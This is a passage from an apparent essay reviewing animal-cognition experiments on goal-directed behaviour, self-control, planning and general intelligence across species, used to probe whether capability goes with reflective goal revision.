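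Seed, Clayton and colleagues, in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, describe two criteria for calling such behaviour goal-directed. It must change as soon as the goal's value changes, even if the animal has had no chance to see what its action now leads to. It must also change when the action stops producing the outcome.

A rat that meets the criteria has at least the minimum needed for a goal that could be revised. The philosopher Ruth Millikan has suggested that many animals lack even this. Danón (2026) explains in *Animal Thought* that Millikan thinks such animals have only "pushmi-pullyu representations", which describe a situation and direct action in one step, without inference. A rat with only these representations would presumably have kept pressing, since the lever looked the same as before.

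### Why the rat has to taste it

Adams and Dickinson's method does not show how the food lost its value. The rat might have learned that illness follows the food. Or the illness might have changed how the food tastes to the rat, which the rat would discover only when it next ate the food.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments that tested how illness changes a rat's desire for sugar water. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then fell ill once. If they had learned that illness follows sugar water, they should have pressed less from then on. But only the rats that drank sugar water again before the test pressed less. The animal learns what an outcome is worth by consuming it, which psychologists call incentive learning.

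The same thing happens when an animal's needs change. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that rats trained to press a lever for food pellets while hungry pressed just as much after getting plenty to eat, unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Burton and Balleine (2022) report similar results for thirst, warmth, sex and drugs in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*. Even the link between hunger and food seems to require some learning, since hungry rat pups looked for food only if they had eaten while hungry before.

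In the 1990s, however, Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a food after one bout of illness, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues traced the disagreement to how close an action is to the food. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sugar water. After one bout of illness, the rats cut back on the action that came just before the sugar water but not on the earlier one. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again also cut back on the earlier action. So the rule that a rat must taste the food again first applies mainly to actions that don't come just before the food.

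Both the illness and the new state of hunger change an outcome's value through experience. The rat then uses the new value sensibly, pressing less for something it no longer likes, but it didn't arrive at that value by thinking about the food. It is a bit like someone who loved oysters until some made her ill, and now can't swallow one.

Values learned this way can also lead to poor choices. Seed and colleagues describe starlings that learned about a blue key while hungry and a red key while partly fed. The blue key brought food after 15 seconds and the red key after 10. The birds later preferred the blue key, although the timing of their pecks showed that they remembered both delays accurately. They apparently valued the blue key more because its food had arrived when they were hungrier. Locusts make a similar mistake with smells, probably because hunger makes a smell seem stronger when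 they first learn it.

### Habits look like loyalty to a goal

A rat that has pressed a lever for long enough may keep pressing even after the food has lost its value. Burton and Balleine explain that reward can strengthen a direct association between a situation and a movement. The sight of the lever then triggers pressing regardless of the food's current value.

The rat keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the food, and it may leave the food uneaten. An experimenter who saw only the pressing could easily mistake this for the goal integrity of a paperclip maximiser, which persists because it still wants paperclips.

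Habits of this kind are surprisingly hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure with a test in which responding prevents the reward. People in a laboratory usually train for far less time than rats, relative to their prior experience, and they often know they are being tested, so these results may not mean that people monitor their goals more closely than rats do.

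The opposite error is also possible. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the experimenter hasn't made the reward worthless, a person who keeps responding may seem to be acting out of habit when she still wants the reward. Any claim that an animal failed to update its goal therefore needs a separate check that the goal had lost its value.

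### From macaques to mealworms

Researchers have also tested devaluation in animals other than rats, usually by letting the animal eat one food until it wants no more. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes mice that pressed less for a flavour they had just filled up on, provided their training had been short. In *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, monkeys chose between objects covering two different foods. Once full of one food, they switched to the objects covering the other. *The drive to strive* reports that macaques with damage to the amygdala, a deep brain structure that helps attach value to things, mostly failed to adjust this way.

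Feeding an animal until it is full probably changes its priorities more than its values. A monkey that has had enough peanuts will want them again the next day, whereas a rat with a taste aversion to a food may avoid it for a long time.

Insects also pass some versions of the test. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024), in *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, trained mealworms, which are beetle larvae, to turn into one arm of a Y-shaped maze for a slice of apple. In a separate dish, ten larvae then got a drop of lemon juice straight after eating apple, and ten others got it straight after eating wheat bran. On the first trial back in the maze, none of the apple-and-lemon larvae entered the apple arm, while all the others did. Over five trials, the first group chose that arm 14.5% of the time on average and the second group 58%, with the second group choosing it less often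 as no apple appeared.

Dissegna and colleagues conclude that mealworms can act intentionally. Their result meets the first of the two criteria for goal-directed behaviour, but they didn't test whether the larvae understood that turning into the arm led to the apple. The larvae might have stopped being attracted to a place they associated with the apple.

Crickets show the same shift from flexible to fixed behaviour as rats, in a task that involves no trained action. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) describes thirsty crickets that learned to associate a smell with water. After four training trials on one day, they ignored the smell once they had drunk their fill. After four trials a day for three days, they responded to it even after drinking their fill. Twelve trials in a single day didn't have this effect, so the spacing mattered more than the amount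 of practice. Honey bees and fruit flies also respond less to a smell once the reward it predicts has lost its value.

Sensitivity to devaluation appears in such different species that it probably doesn't increase with general capability. If a beetle larva can stop pursuing a food that has turned unpleasant, doing so can't require much intelligence, and it isn't obvious how a more capable animal would do better on the same test.

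### Reversal learning measures new means

The most common measure of "behavioural flexibility" is reversal learning. An animal learns that food is under the black cup and never under the white one. Once it reliably picks the black cup, the experimenter puts the food under the white cup instead and measures how quickly the animal switches. An animal that switches quickly is good at dropping an outdated method, but its goal is still to get the food.

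Reversal learning can't easily be used to rank species either. *Flexible behavior or flexible methods?*, a review of 206 studies published between 2014 and 2023, found that 99% tested only one of eight broad groups, such as birds or rodents. Standards also differed between groups, as humans typically had to get 90% of trials right before the swap, while the usual threshold for birds, fish and invertebrates was 80% to 84%.

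That difference affects how easily an animal can pass by guessing. Suppose the experimenter scores trials in blocks of ten and the animal guesses between two cups. It has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right in a block, but only a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine. Over ten blocks, it would pass the easier standard at least once about 43% of the time and the harder one about 10% of the time. Some animals that "reversed" quickly may therefore never have learned the original rule very well.

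The review also found that experimenters gave extra training before the swap in two-thirds of studies of amphibians and reptiles, but in fewer than 30% of studies of other groups. Extra training can turn an action into a habit, so a lizard might look rigid because experimenters trained it for longer.

### A pigeon that removes its own temptation

People sometimes put a later temptation out of reach in advance, for instance by leaving their credit card at home. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green showed in 1972 that pigeons do something similar, even though the strategy seems very reflective.

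Rachlin and Green let pigeons choose between two seconds' access to grain immediately and four seconds' access after a four-second delay. The pigeons always took the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a wait, one key led to the same choice as before, and the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. When the wait was short, the pigeons pecked the key that led to the choice and then took the smaller reward. When the wait was long, they tended to peck the key that removed the smaller reward.

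A simple formula predicts this. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value steeply over the first few seconds of delay and more slowly after that:

value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

Here *k* measures how impatient the animal is. With *k* = 1 and delays in seconds, the pigeon's two rewards have the following values:

| Extra wait before both rewards | Two units, available first | Four units, four seconds later |
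| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 / 1 = 2.0 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |
| 10 seconds | 2 / 11 ≈ 0.18 | 4 / 15 ≈ 0.27 |

The preference switches when the extra wait is three seconds, because 2 / 4 and 4 / 8 are both 0.5. With any longer wait, the larger reward is worth more, and so is the key that guarantees it. The pigeon can come to prefer that key because the other one has usually led to the smaller reward, without having to predict that it will give in to temptation.

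This explanation depends on the shape of the curve. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value every second. If that fraction were a quarter, the immediate reward would be worth 2 and the delayed one about 1.27. Adding ten seconds to both delays would shrink both to about 6% of those values, so the smaller reward would still win and the pigeon would never bind itself. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reports that animals' choices generally don't fit the exponential pattern and fit something like the hyperbolic one better.

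A discount curve can therefore explain the pigeon's behaviour without assuming that it has any attitude towards its own desires. At each moment the pigeon does whatever it values most, and its priorities change as time passes. A person who leaves her credit card at home may also be following a discount curve, or she may have what Frankfurt called a second-order desire, in this case a wish not to want another pair of shoes. We couldn't tell which from her behaviour alone.

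### Waiting for something better

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, defines self-control as getting a more valuable outcome by accepting a longer delay or greater effort. The animal must know of at least two options, and the one it prefers must require more time or effort. By this definition, reaching around a transparent tube for food, a task used in a well-known comparison of 36 species, measures an animal's ability to inhibit a movement, not its self-control.

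In an exchange task, the animal holds a modest piece of food and can swap it for a better one if it doesn't eat it first. In an accumulation task, treats pile up until the animal takes them. Brucks, Petelle and colleagues (2021), in *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, collected the longest waits from earlier studies, most of which used exchange:

| Longest wait | Animals |
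| --- | --- |
| 640 seconds | Carrion crows |
| 600 seconds | Long-tailed macaques |
| 480 seconds | Chimpanzees |
| 160 seconds | Ravens, keas, capuchins, Tonkean macaques |
| 120 seconds | Rhesus macaques |
| 80 seconds | Goffin's cockatoos |

Cuttlefish fall in the lower part of this range. In a 2021 experiment by Alexandra Schnell and colleagues, they passed up a piece of prawn and waited 50 to 130 seconds for live shrimp, which they preferred.

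The list doesn't resemble any familiar ranking of intelligence, since two kinds of macaque are nearly at opposite ends. Brucks and colleagues caution that differences in method can strongly affect the results. One African grey parrot waited up to 15 minutes when its keeper told it to "wait", while three others were unable to wait in an accumulation task. The cockatoos waited 80 seconds for better food but only 20 seconds for more of the same.

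Diet probably matters as well. Chimpanzees, which hunt, waited longer than bonobos, which can usually find plants to eat close by. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues point out that waiting is also risky, because a rival may take the food, a predator may turn up, or the reward may never arrive. Children don't wait as long when the adults around them have proved unreliable, which looks more like good judgement than weak will.

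An animal that waits a long time for a larger reward may just want that reward more, so the wait alone doesn't show that it is acting against a present desire. Tasks in which the animal must keep resisting give better evidence. Beran describes one in which a monkey first chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. If it picks the larger one, treats arrive one by one within its reach, and stop arriving as soon as it eats any. Capuchins often chose the larger reward and then ate so early that they ended up with less than the small reward. Chimpanzees more often waited for the full amount.

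Chimpanzees also seem to distract themselves from temptation. In a 2007 experiment by Evans and Beran, sweets accumulated in a container for as long as a chimpanzee left them alone. The chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys, and played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach than when they were piling up out of reach. If the chimpanzees had been playing out of boredom, it shouldn't have mattered whether they could grab the sweets. Researchers have since linked similar distracting behaviour to longer waits in dogs, wolves and an African grey parrot.

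The clearest case of an animal acting against a present desire is a chimpanzee that plays with a toy while holding out for more sweets. It may be using some procedural metacognition if it picks up the toy when it feels its restraint slipping. Or it may have learned from experience that playing tends to end with more sweets. Either way, it resists the sweets to get more of them, whereas a dieter might resist cake because she wants to care less about food.

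Within a species, more capable individuals may also have more self-control. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues cite a link between self-control and general intelligence in humans and chimpanzees, and the cuttlefish that waited longest were also quicker at learning tasks. If these correlations hold up, they support a connection between capability and patience. A patient animal may be better at pursuing its goals, but that gives no reason to think it questions them more.

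### Storing food for tomorrow

Planning could bring an animal closer to reflecting on its desires if the animal had to consider a desire it doesn't currently have. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, only humans can do this. On this view, other animals may act in ways that help them later, as squirrels do when they bury nuts, but they act on present needs and can't anticipate future ones.

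The best-known evidence against the hypothesis comes from scrub jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. In a 2007 study by Raby and colleagues, jays spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and other mornings in one where they got none. When they unexpectedly had the chance to store food in the evening, they put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. In a second experiment, described by Seed and colleagues, the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and kibble in the other. They stored mostly kibble in the peanut compartment and peanuts in the kibble compartment, as if to ensure a varied breakfast in either one.

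The psychologist Sara Shettleworth objected that the jays might follow a rule of thumb to spread each food around, which would lead them to store peanuts away from places they already associated with peanuts. Seed and colleagues propose testing this by serving both foods in both compartments, with kibble in the morning and peanuts in the afternoon in one, and the reverse order in the other. A jay planning for breakfast would still store peanuts in the compartment that served kibble in the morning, while a jay that only spread its stores would have no reason to treat the compartments differently.

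In another 2007 experiment, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used satiety to make jays' present and future desires differ. The jays ate one food until they didn't want any more of it before storing food, and filled up on a different one before recovering their stores. At first they stored the food they currently wanted, but after experiencing the consequences, they began to store the one they would want later. They were then acting against a present desire for the sake of a future one, although they had to make the mistake before they corrected it. A bird that linked the memory of storing a food with the pleasure of finding it later could learn to do the same without imagining its future hunger.

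Apes and ravens have saved tools for later use. In 2006 Mulcahy and Call let bonobos and orangutans choose from a set of tools, only some of which would work on a device that held grapes. The apes had to take a tool to another room, wait an hour, and bring it back when they could reach the device again. They did so more often than expected by chance, and in a further test one ape of each species did it after a night's sleep. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath reported that ravens chose a tool they could use on a box 15 minutes or 17 hours later, and often passed up a small piece of food to do so. The ravens also saved tokens to exchange for a better reward.

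These animals may well have wanted the grapes or the treat when they chose, so they weren't necessarily preparing for a need they didn't yet have. In 2018 Johan Lind challenged the results on other grounds, using computer simulations to show that a learning model that can't imagine the future could reproduce the choices of both the apes and the ravens. Before the test, the right tool had repeatedly led to food, so it had become valuable in itself. Suppose a raven has come to value the tool at 5, a piece of kibble at 2 and a useless object at 0. It will take the tool even when it could have the kibble, and its choice will look like both planning and self-control.

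As with the models of opt-out tests, a good fit doesn't prove that the ravens used this process. But if Lind's account is right and the tool became valuable in itself, the ravens in a sense acquired a new goal, much like the driver who grows fond of her route to the shop. They would have acquired it through repeated reward, without reflecting on whether tools are worth having.

Even on the most generous interpretation, the animals in the planning studies foresee a desire without assessing it. A jay that expects to be hungry tomorrow takes its hunger as a given and prepares for it. Bostrom's prospective parent goes further by foreseeing a desire she has never had and choosing to acquire it.

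### The kinds of change found so far

Four of the five kinds of goal change now have evidence behind them:

| Kind of change | Main evidence | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Reversal learning, saving tools | All major groups of vertebrates, some invertebrates |
| Priority among existing goals | Eating one food until full, the pigeons' early commitment | Mice, macaques, pigeons, crickets |
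| Value through experience | Illness after eating, tasting a food in a new state of hunger | Rats, starlings; probably bees and mealworms |
| Acting against a present desire | Waiting beside a reward, self-distraction, storing an unwanted food | Apes, monkeys, crows, parrots, dogs, cuttlefish, jays |
| Reflective goal revision | None of these experiments tested it | None |

Changes of means, priority and value appear in animals with very small brains, so they don't distinguish more capable species from less capable ones. Acting against a present desire might distinguish them to some extent, but the methods differ too much to tell.

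None of these methods was designed to detect reflective goal revision, so the blank in the last row doesn't mean that apes and crows failed a test of it. In devaluation experiments, the experimenter changes the animal's experience of the reward, and delay and planning tasks only work if the animal keeps wanting the reward.

### What a test without language would need

A suitable test would have to exclude each of the simpler changes in turn. It would need at least the following:

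1. A final goal. In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues described rhesus monkeys that took apart mechanical puzzles again and again for no food, which is a better candidate than pressing a lever.
2. Evidence against the goal that doesn't work by changing the animal's body or giving it a new taste of the outcome. Otherwise the result could be ordinary devaluation.
3. A comparison with evidence that is just as striking but gives no reason to change, like the leaf in the chimpanzee experiments.
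4. A score based on the animal's first opportunity to act, before it can learn by trial and error.
5. A later check in which the old goal is available at no cost and nothing better is on offer. An animal that had only changed its priorities or restrained itself should go back to it.
6. Some sign that the animal considered the goal, such as looking for more information about whether it is worth pursuing.

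Evidence against a goal is by far the hardest of these to supply. The desire would have to be based on something an experimenter could explain away, as the stone explained away the rattle. An acquired dislike might qualify. Suppose an ape drinks from a certain trough and eats mango, then falls ill and comes to dislike mango. It later sees some companions fall ill after drinking from the trough without eating mango, while others eat mango and stay well. The trough evidently caused the ape's illness. Apes in a comparison group would see only companions that had done both, so they couldn't tell whether the mango or the trough was the cause.

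If the apes with the informative evidence went back to mango before tasting it again, and the other apes did not, they would have done something that the rats in the incentive-learning experiments showed no sign of doing. An ape that ate its first mouthful with obvious disgust would have overruled its dislike, while one that ate it happily might have lost the dislike.

Even this result would have a simpler explanation. The ape might have stopped believing that mango causes illness, and its liking for mango might have returned as a result, without the ape thinking about what it likes. A philosopher could also insist, as Häggström did about the paperclip maximiser, that the ape's real goal had always been to eat harmless food. The mango experiment would therefore show at most that evidence can change a desire without new experience. To show reflection, the ape would also have to investigate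 the reasons for its dislike when they were in doubt, for example by going to watch the trough before deciding about the mango.

People would have to take the same test, and they might not do well. The psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. He later learned that a stomach virus was responsible, but he still found the sauce disgusting, even though he knew his dislike was unfounded. If most adults reacted to the mango as he did to the sauce, an ape's failure would be weak evidence of a difference between apes and humans.

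## Comparisons of general capability across species

Even with a perfect test of goal revision, the comparative argument would also need a measure of general capability that works for macaques, ravens and chimpanzees alike.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that such a measure would have nothing to detect. His null hypothesis was that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in the kinds of mental process they have or in how efficiently they use them. If a monkey solves a problem that a goldfish fails, the goldfish might have been less hungry or unable to see the display properly. Macphail thought that such "contextual variables" could account for any apparent difference between these species. He made an exception for humans because he believed only they had a special capacity for language.

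If he was right, goldfish, crows and chimpanzees would be equally capable, and any link between capability and goal revision would rest only on the contrast between humans and other animals.

Most of Macphail's early commentators were hostile, but later researchers have accepted part of his hypothesis. Frontiers in Psychology's *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2021) collects papers on it by researchers who study pigeons, eels, marine mammals and spiders. Nearly all accepted that species don't differ in kind, partly because birds have matched primates in some tests of number and of telling words from non-words. Most rejected his claim that species don't differ in degree either, and thought that some learn faster or use an ability more flexibly. The comparative argument needs only differences of degree, so it can still hold if they are right. The editors add that researchers must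 rule out differences in perception, motor skill and motivation before reporting a difference in intelligence.

Colombo and Scarf, in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, prefer to compare specific capacities that researchers can define and measure. This seems like good advice for psychologists, but the comparative argument can't be made that way, because it is about capability in general.

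### Brain size and neuron counts

Brain size is the oldest substitute for a test of intelligence. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes how researchers began with absolute size, then noticed that bigger animals have bigger brains however they use them. Many switched to relative size. They fit a curve that predicts brain size from body size and measure how far each species lies above or below it. An animal with a 15-gram brain scores well if the curve predicts 10 grams for its body size, even though a cow's brain is many times heavier.

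Neuron counts are a newer candidate measure of general capability. Chappell cites work by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that the brains of songbirds and parrots contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain.

All three measure the brain, and whether differences in the brain affect behavior has to be shown separately. There is some experimental evidence that they do. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, and the large-brained females did better on a numerical learning test. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across species, but it comes from one test in one species of fish.

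### How a general factor is extracted

Psychologists who study people rarely rely on brain size, because they can use test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. To turn it into a single number, a researcher does roughly the following:

1. Give the same individuals several different tests.
2. Work out the correlation between every pair of tests.
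3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between individuals as possible.
4. Check that every test contributes positively to this sum.

The weighted sum is the general factor, or *g*. In people, it typically explains around 40% of the variation in test performance, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017).

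Studies of other animals have reported similar or higher figures, between 30% and 60%, as *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes. These percentages are easy to misread, because they depend heavily on how many tests there are. If *n* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the share of variation that the factor explains is

share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

When tests correlate weakly, at 0.185, a single factor explains about 46% of the variation across three tests, 32% across six and 23% across twenty. It would explain 33% across three tests even if they were uncorrelated.

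*Wild psychometrics* reports how twenty wild New Zealand robins performed on six tests, including spatial memory and inhibitory control. Most pairs of tests correlated weakly and not significantly, yet the first factor explained over 34% of the variation. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.21. Randomisation tests suggested that the factor was not due to chance, but a robin's score on one test would be a poor predictor of its score on another.

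In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between scores on different cognitive tests in various species. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. On average, one test therefore accounts for only about 3% of the variation in another (0.185 squared is about 0.034). Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

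The average correlation of 0.185 between animals' scores on different tests may understate how closely the underlying abilities are connected, because the scores are noisy and noise weakens correlations. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, by Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, puts the repeatability of such scores at 0.15 to 0.28, where 1 would mean that individuals differ from each other in exactly the same way every time. If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.28, even perfectly correlated abilities will show a correlation of only about 0.28. An average of 0.185 could therefore come from barely connected abilities, or from closely connected abilities measured with unreliable tests.

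Noise that affects all the tests in the same way can instead inflate the correlations between them. A bird that is hungry all week, for example, will try harder on every test. *Individual differences in zebra finch cognition* acknowledges that the common factor it found might reflect motivation rather than intelligence. A common factor may also appear because the tests are less varied than they seem. If birds can solve all six tests by associative learning, the factor will measure only how quickly they form associations.

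Burkart and colleagues consider the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but they don't treat a statistical factor alone as proof of it. They also want evidence that the factor predicts reasoning and flexible behavior in other settings. Research on rodents increasingly meets this standard, but there has been strikingly little such work on primates and birds. Some critics who commented on their article argued that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction that can't be used to infer how minds evolved. A positive manifold, in which scores on different tests are positively correlated, could also arise without any general ability. Separate skills could help each other develop as an animal grows up. For example, a good memory could help it learn about space. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) add evidence from pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure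 in pigeons (Columba livia)*. They built a test battery for pigeons because pigeons, humans and other primates often take similar tests.

Even strong evidence for a general factor within pigeons would not help much with the comparative argument. It would show that some pigeons do better across tasks than others, perhaps because they were healthier as chicks. Settling whether pigeons as a species are less capable than crows takes data from several species.

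### Ranking the primates

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, made the most careful attempt to compare general capability across primates. They chose primates partly because most have good eyesight and capable hands, which makes the same test reasonably fair to all. They gathered published experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) and sorted them into nine kinds of problem. In one, an animal had to work out which of several crossing strings was tied to food, and in another it had to move food past the bends in a wire. In a memory test, animals watched food being hidden in a series of rooms. Chimpanzees later chose the right container 90% of the time with ten rooms, while macaques did so 80% of the time with five.

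The results of different experiments weren't on a common scale, so Deaner and colleagues used only the order in which the genera finished. Their model treats each genus's performance in a given experiment as a sum:

performance = general ability + bonus or penalty for that kind of problem + chance

None of the middle term's bonuses or penalties for a genus on a particular kind of task was statistically significant. If primate minds were collections of separate skills, this term should matter a great deal, since a genus might be very good at string tasks and very poor at memory tasks. General ability alone correctly predicted 194 of the 229 comparisons between pairs of genera (84.7%), and putting the middle term back in did not raise that number. The great apes ranked highest. Deaner later told Discover, in *What are the smartest primates*, that his findings support absolute brain size over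 relative brain size.

The figure of 84.7% somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Deaner and colleagues tested the model on the same comparisons they had fitted it to. They also left out procedures that had found no difference between genera, so the analysis shows that the differences tend to be consistent but not how common they are. Some samples were very small, and in one memory experiment a single orangutan, chimpanzee and gorilla each represented a whole genus. Still, small samples would be unlikely to produce such a consistent order by chance, and a bias favoring apes would have to affect nine quite different kinds of problem to explain the result.

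In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) reached a similar conclusion without laboratory tests. They counted published reports of behavior such as innovation, tool use and social learning, and found that primate species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. This method avoids the problem of unfair tests, but people write more reports about animals they watch more. The reports are also concentrated in a few genera. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, three genera (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) account for 96% of recorded tool use in an earlier primate database. Those three remain far above average after a correction for research effort, but a correlation that depends on a few extreme cases is a poor guide to differences among the other primates.

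### The case against a single scale

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, think the search for a general scale is a mistake because there is not "one cognition". They argue that skills such as tool use, cooperation and taking another's perspective evolved separately, each in response to particular demands, and that people expect them to occur together only because they do in humans. Dogs follow a pointing finger to hidden food, but most apes don't unless they have had a lot of contact with people. Apes in the wild rarely tell each other where food is, so they have had little need to evolve the skill.

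Examples like this are compatible with Deaner's model, which allows for special talents as well as general ability. Burkart and colleagues also point out that an animal can build up a specialized skill by learning, as a driver does with changing gear, so having such a skill doesn't prove that it evolved ready-made. But Bräuer and colleagues compare chimpanzees, dogs and crows, whereas Deaner and colleagues compared only primates, and only on problems about the physical world. It is quite possible that primates fall roughly along one scale and that no such scale covers dogs and crows as well.

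The choice of problems can affect whether a scale of capability ranks a human toddler well above a chimpanzee or about level with one. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a large test battery by Herrmann and colleagues, in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and much better on social ones.

### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

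In the largest experimental comparison of species, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on only two tasks rather than a battery.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through one of its open ends. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food straight ahead, but must resist reaching directly for it and use an open end as before. Its score is the percentage of ten trials in which it tries an open end first.

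In the A-not-B task, an animal gets used to finding food under container A. The experimenter then moves the food to container B while the animal watches. The animal fails if it searches under A.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, with larger-brained species tending to show better control. Relative brain size had no significant effect across all the species, though it did predict scores among primates. Social group size was not a strong predictor. However, 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds, so the link with brain volume may not hold as well across other groups of animals.

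Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to 25 more birds, all from the crow family. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, then tried it on 33 great tits, which weigh about 18 grams each. Here are some of the scores alongside those from 2014:

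| Species | Correct first moves | Brain volume (cm³) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Great tit (used to a cylinder) | 80% | 0.44 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
| Zebra finch | 52.2% | 0.44 |
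| Song sparrow | 26.5% | 1.06 |

A great tit's brain has 3% of the volume of a raven's and about 0.1% of a chimpanzee's, yet great tits did as well as macaques. Some mammals also outscored species with larger brains. Coyotes scored higher than wolves, and capuchins scored slightly higher than gorillas, though their brains are about a seventh of the size.

Brain volume did predict the scores within a sample of ten bird species, including the three from the crow family. Chappell concludes that absolute brain size matters within a group of related animals but can't explain differences between groups. Neuron counts may explain part of the gap. If a raven's brain has twice as many neurons as a primate brain of the same size, it is roughly equivalent to a primate brain of 29 cm³. That is still less than a tenth the size of a chimpanzee's, though the extra neurons in the forebrain might help close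 the gap.

The scores also don't show that ravens and chimpanzees are equally good at restraining themselves. Both species got everything right, so the test was too easy to reveal any difference between them, just as a quiz on the seven times table might not reveal the difference between a mathematician and a bright ten-year-old.

### What the cylinder task measures

The great tit results also show how easily a species' score can change. Eleven of the birds had a transparent cylinder in their cage from two days before training began, and they scored 80%. The other 22, with either a flat transparent wall or nothing, scored 61%. That 19-point difference is larger than the gap between macaques' and capuchins' scores. Even among the birds that had the cylinder, only three of the eleven succeeded on the first trial. The average over ten trials seems to depend a good deal on how fast a bird learns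 about transparent cylinders.

This makes the crows' results harder to interpret, because Kabadayi and colleagues' birds had lived with transparent objects since they were young, and Isaksson and colleagues could not find out from the 2014 report whether its animals had. Four of the bird species in that comparison improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning what the tube was. The crows may therefore have had more relevant experience than some of the animals they matched or beat.

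The A-not-B task has more serious problems. Kabadayi and colleagues left it out of their experiment, partly because each animal in the 2014 study had only one trial. An animal also failed if it searched a third container, in the middle, that had never held food, even though it had no habit of looking there to overcome. In other research, New Caledonian crows did better on the task after being trained to follow the movements of a human hand, so a failure might mean only that an animal lost track of the food.

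*Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, nevertheless uses these data to argue that only monkeys and apes can hold back a tempting response, because they were the only group that did better than chance on the A-not-B task. The 2014 team had found that scores rose with brain size in monkeys and apes (*p* < 0.01) but not in other mammals (*p* = 0.71), which is a good reason to doubt a general law about brain size. The A-not-B result is much weaker evidence that only monkeys and apes have this ability, because the data covered only a handful of bird species and a single rodent, too few to show that either group lacks it.

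A broader review suggests that the trouble isn't confined to these two tasks. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, examined 143 papers on inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an impulsive or learned response. They conclude that the usual tests often lack reliability and validity, so an animal's score may change when it retakes a test and may not reflect the ability in question. Results from different tests often disagree, and it is still unclear whether inhibitory control is one ability or several, such as stopping a movement, dropping an old rule and ignoring a distraction.

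Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, but they scored poorly enough on the cylinder task to prompt a paper titled *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* If the two tests measured the same thing, parrots should do well on both. So the 2014 result is best read only as a link between brain volume and performance on one task, found mostly in primates.

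### Which measure the comparative argument can use

The most defensible measure of general capability is a score across many unrelated problems, like the one Deaner and colleagues worked out for primates. It reflects what animals do and doesn't depend on any theory about brains. Ideally, one team would test every species on the same problems, including social ones, using the same procedure.

The measure of general capability should exclude self-control, as it excludes reflection on goals, because counting it would assume part of the link between capability and goal revision. This mistake is easy to make with the 2014 comparison, because its finding that species with bigger brains show more self-control sounds like evidence that more capable species have more control over their goals.

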